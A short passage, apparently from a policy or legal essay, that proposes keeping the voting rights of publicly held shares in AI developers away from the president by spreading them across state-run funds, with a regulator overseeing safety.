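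The most direct response to *Slaughter* would be to keep the votes away from the president altogether. Congress could divide the shares among funds run by several states, whose officials he cannot dismiss. Governors would also want favors from developers, but they would belong to different parties, and no single governor could direct every developer. The law could provide that if the courts reject any independent arrangement, the fund keeps its dividends but loses its votes. A regulator would then oversee safety, and companies and the public could challenge its decisions.
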